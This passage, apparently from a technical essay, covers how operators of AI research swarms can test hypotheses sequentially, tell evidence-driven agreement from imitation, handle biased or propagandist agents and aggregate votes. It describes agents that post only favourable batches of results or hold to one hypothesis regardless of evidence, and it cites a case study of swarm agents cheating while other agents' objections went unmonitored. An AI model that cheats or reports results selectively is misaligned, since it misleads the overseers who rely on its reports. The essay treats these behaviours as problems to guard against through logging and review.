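| 2 | Success | 0.67 | Success | 0.67 |
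| 3 | Success | 1.33 | Failure | 0.22 |
| 4 | Success | 2.67 | Failure | 0.07 |
| 5 | Success | 5.33 | Failure | 0.02 (drop) |
| 6 | Success | 10.67 | | |
| 7 | Success | 21.33 (accept) | | |

An agent that drops a method after its first poor score would have dropped both methods after one run. This rule would lose a fifth of all good methods on the first run, and only 13 percent would survive nine runs. In this example, Wald's test drops a good method about 3.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 5 percent target because the likelihood ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. However, Wald's test takes about eight runs on average to drop a poor method, while dropping methods at the first poor score takes fewer than two.

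The test also ignores how plausible the hypothesis seemed at the start, which matters a lot for minority hypotheses. Suppose a swarm gives a hypothesis a 10 percent chance and drops anything that falls below 5 percent. One failure cuts the chance to under 4 percent, so the swarm drops the hypothesis. The calculation is correct, and the decision would be reasonable if the 10 percent rested on evidence. But in a swarm of similar agents, that figure may reflect only one language model's bias, so it is safer to require the same amount of evidence against every hypothesis.

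An operator who would rather waste runs than miss a good hypothesis can set β to 1 percent. The drop threshold then falls to 1 in 95, and dropping a poor method takes about 12 runs instead of eight.

For numerical scores, let x be a run's margin over the baseline, δ the improvement that matters and σ the standard deviation between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, each run adds

δ(x − δ/2)/σ²

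to the natural logarithm of the ratio. In the earlier example of noisy scores, σ was 1.5 points and δ was one point. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 12 runs in that case, while a test of fixed length needs 25 for the same error rates.

This arithmetic assumes that every run tests the same thing. If agents fix a bug after the third run, the first three failures came from the old code, and the program should reset the ratio to 1. An agent could keep fixing and resetting forever, so the operator should also limit the number of resets. The test can also drag on when the truth lies between the two claims, so it needs a maximum number of runs, after which the hypothesis counts as undecided, not refuted.

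### Evidence or imitation?

As rivals drop out, the remaining agents come to agree, and the operator needs to know whether the evidence persuaded them. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, studied agreement that can't come from imitation. They trained neural networks to predict the motion of simple mechanical systems. The networks differed only in their random starting values and never exchanged information.

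Physicists have two classic ways to derive such motion from a single formula. The Hamiltonian approach uses the sum of the kinetic and potential energies, and the Lagrangian approach usually uses their difference. Each network learned its own formula for each system, along with a shared rule for turning formulas into predictions. The rule could draw on 172 terms. Fu and colleagues then checked whether the two energies had the same sign in the learned formula, as in the Hamiltonian approach, or opposite signs, as in the Lagrangian approach.

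When the data covered only a spring or a pendulum, more than 90 percent of the networks learned something close to the Hamiltonian version. Fu and colleagues then added harder systems one at a time, including gravity and a spring moving at near-light speeds, and the networks moved to the Lagrangian version. Some networks that had fitted the early systems well failed on the later ones.

So almost all the networks arrived at the same Hamiltonian description without any contact, but richer data made them switch to a Lagrangian one. Fu and colleagues point out that they supplied the data in coordinates that prevent the Hamiltonian description from fitting the harder systems, so the switch to the Lagrangian isn't very surprising.

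Language models also agree when they have no contact with each other. They did so when they proposed research hypotheses, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports the same for trading signals. If isolated agents agree, they can't have copied each other, but shared training may still explain the agreement.

A test for copying has to change the number of supporters while the evidence stays the same. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) did this by giving each model seven peers and varying how many of them opposed a wrong answer. When none did, small models adopted the wrong answer 28 percent of the time. The rate was still 25 percent with two opponents but dropped to 3.5 percent with four of the seven opposed, so the small models were mostly following the majority. Large models adopted the wrong answer only 7 percent of the time with no opponents, and less often with each one added.

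An operator can combine these ideas by giving part of the swarm's work to fresh agents, each in isolation.

| What the fresh agents receive | What it suggests if they pick the swarm's favourite |
|---|---|
| The question alone | They favoured it before seeing any evidence |
| The question and all the raw results, but no opinions | The results support it, unless the first group picked it just as often |
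| The same results with the rival methods' names swapped | They are ignoring the results |
| The question and the swarm's opinions, but no results | They follow the crowd |

If evidence produced the agreement, the second group should pick the favourite much more often than the first, and the third group should switch to the rival. These checks take little computing because they need no new experiments, but they can't detect a fault in the experiments themselves. To find such a fault, a few isolated agents have to write their own code and repeat the decisive test from the beginning.

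### Dissenters who never give in

Protecting dissent also protects agents that no evidence can persuade. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner added such an agent to Zollman's model and concluded that it keeps a community of honest truth-seekers from ever converging on the truth. The agent's results are biased as well as its opinions. In a swarm, such an agent could be one whose prompt tells it to defend one hypothesis, or one whose measurement code has a bug that favours that hypothesis.

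*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) also extends Zollman's model, and shows that an interested party can mislead people even with genuine results. The model is based on the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s publicised independent studies that suited it and published its own research selectively. It adds policy makers, who run no experiments and initially doubt the better of two methods. A propagandist sends them only the results that favour the worse one. In many settings, the scientists identified the better method while the policy makers became almost certain that it was the worse one.

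The propagandist did best when the two methods were nearly equal and the studies were small, because chance then produces more misleading results. For the same reason, a propagandist who runs experiments should split them into the smallest possible studies. For example, an agent with a budget of 50 runs might want to discredit a method that beats the baseline in 55 percent of runs. If it divides the runs into ten batches of five, about four batches will contain more failures than successes, and it can post only those. A single batch of 50 would contain more failures than successes only about 20 percent of the time.

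Slow agreement can help researchers but harm the people who rely on them. Weatherall and colleagues found that when the propagandist had more influence than the scientists, policy makers did better if the scientists settled the question quickly, because a longer debate gave the propagandist more misleading results to pass on.

A swarm operator has defences that governments lacked against tobacco companies. The system can log every run automatically, so no agent can hide its failures. The operator can also require a minimum size before a test counts, and send readers the full log or a random sample of it. In the model, policy makers who heard from more of the scientists were harder to deceive.

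Readers can also discount a doubtful source. One of Holman and Bruner's two remedies lets agents choose whom to trust. Weatherall and colleagues describe a version of that model in which scientists ignore data that would be very unlikely if their own beliefs were right. This filter is risky for minority hypotheses because it treats a correct but surprising result the same way as a biased one. Most gastroenterologists of the early 1980s could have used it to dismiss Warren and Marshall's findings about bacteria.

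A gentler method is to lower the weight of a report according to the chance that its author would have written it anyway. Say an honest agent posts a favourable report 80 percent of the time if its hypothesis is true and 4 percent of the time if it is false. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If there is a one in four chance that the agent posts favourable reports whatever it finds, the ratio is only

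(0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25) / (0.75 · 0.04 + 0.25) = 3.0

A second favourable report from the same agent leaves the combined ratio at 2.9, because an agent that always reports favourably starts to look biased. A successful rerun by an honest agent would multiply the ratio by 20.

The operator can also judge a dissenting agent separately from its hypothesis. Before the tests, every agent, including those in the majority, states what result would change its mind. If an agent can't name one, or ignores that result when it occurs, the operator gives its budget of runs to another agent, which continues testing until the hypothesis reaches the drop threshold.

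### How a final vote loses a correct answer

A minority result can pass every test and still be left out when the swarm writes its conclusions. In *Minority Sentinel*, three agents split two against one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those. A majority vote would discard all 175 correct answers. Always siding with the lone agent would be worse, since it was wrong about three times in four. A useful rule has to identify the cases where the minority is likely to be right.

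In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the *surprisingly popular* rule. Everyone answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the city they know. Suppose that 60 of 100 people say yes and expect 80 percent of the group to agree. The other 40 say no, but they know the mistake is common and expect 70 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 76 percent for yes and 24 percent for no. "No" actually gets 40 percent, far more than predicted, so the rule picks it. This works because the people who know the answer also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who are wrong don't realize the mistake is common.

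In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the rule on 16 groups of four language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it did worse than a majority vote in all 16 groups. On UltraFeedback, where the models judged which of two replies was better, it did better than the vote in 15 of the 16, though often by only a point or two.

Ai and colleagues suggest that language models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule exploits in people. That is hard to reconcile with *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong answer. Their version of the rule may be part of the problem. They estimated the models' predictions from how often each pair gave the same or different answers across the whole set of questions, rather than asking the models for them. Such an average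 can't show that a model recognises a trap in a particular question, which the original rule depends on. An operator could ask each agent how many of the others will agree with it.

Ai and colleagues had more success with weighted votes. If a model answers a question with K options correctly with probability x, the best weight for its vote is

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With two options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 percent of the time gets 0.85. One strong model therefore outvotes two weaker ones, but not three. The method estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17 to 25 percent. Weighting can't help a group of identical agents, because they are equally accurate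 and so get equal weights.

Other methods look at the reasons behind the answers. In *PoTRE* (2026), another agent reads the reasoning of four agents before choosing an answer. When one agent was right but others had outvoted it, this step recovered the correct answer in 22 to 41 percent of cases. Those figures don't count any cases where it overruled a correct majority. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), agents take turns extending one line of reasoning, so a minority can correct a mistake before there is an answer to vote on. This substantially improved accuracy when most of the agents had been told to favour the same wrong answer. Honest agents that share a mistake may be harder to correct, because they have their own reasons for it.

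A summarising agent can also distort the result by giving a weak minority hypothesis too much space. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a fair-minded journalist who passes on one result for each side in every round, repeating an old one when a side has nothing new. This slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better method, although every report was true. A summarising agent makes the same mistake if it gives a paragraph each to a hypothesis with nine successful tests and a hypothesis with one.

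### What to write down

A final report can list every hypothesis with its status, the evidence for that status and the result that would reopen the question. This keeps a minority hypothesis visible without presenting it as equal to the majority's. The table shows how this might look for the swarm that removed the hardest examples from its exam-marking data.

| Status | Hypothesis and evidence | What would reopen or change it |
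|---|---|---|
| Supported | Long examples slow training down. Removing long, correctly labelled ones helped in six of seven runs | The gain disappears when every version trains on the same number of examples |
| Refuted | The hard examples have wrong labels. Correcting the labels helped in one of five runs | Someone finds a fault in the corrected labels |
| Blocked | A larger model would learn from the hard examples. The swarm can't run one | Access to more computing |
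| Untested | The hard examples help if they come last in training. No runs yet | The next free runs |

"Blocked" and "untested" need separate entries because short summaries tend to merge both with "refuted", which leads readers to assume that somebody did the test. Even a refuted hypothesis needs a list of the assumptions behind its test. An entry for Palmer's ulcer study, for example, would have shown that a search with a different stain would reopen the bacterial hypothesis. In a swarm, if an agent finds a bug in the scoring script, a program can use these lists to reopen every hypothesis that the script helped to refute.

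The record should also name the agents that disagree with each verdict, their reasons, and the result that would change their minds. Agents don't always admit that they have stopped considering objections, so a separate reviewer should also read the logs. The reviewer could use the labelling scheme in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which marks a "commitment" wherever an agent's actions imply that it has settled on an answer without full evidence and refuses to revise it.

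Someone who can act on objections also needs to read them. In Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (summarised by Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 472*), agents that objected to other agents' cheating failed to stop it because nobody was monitoring their complaints during the run and they had no power to act on their own. An operator can avoid this by giving one person or agent the authority to pause a line of work and a deadline for answering each objection, either with a test or with a written reason for not running one.
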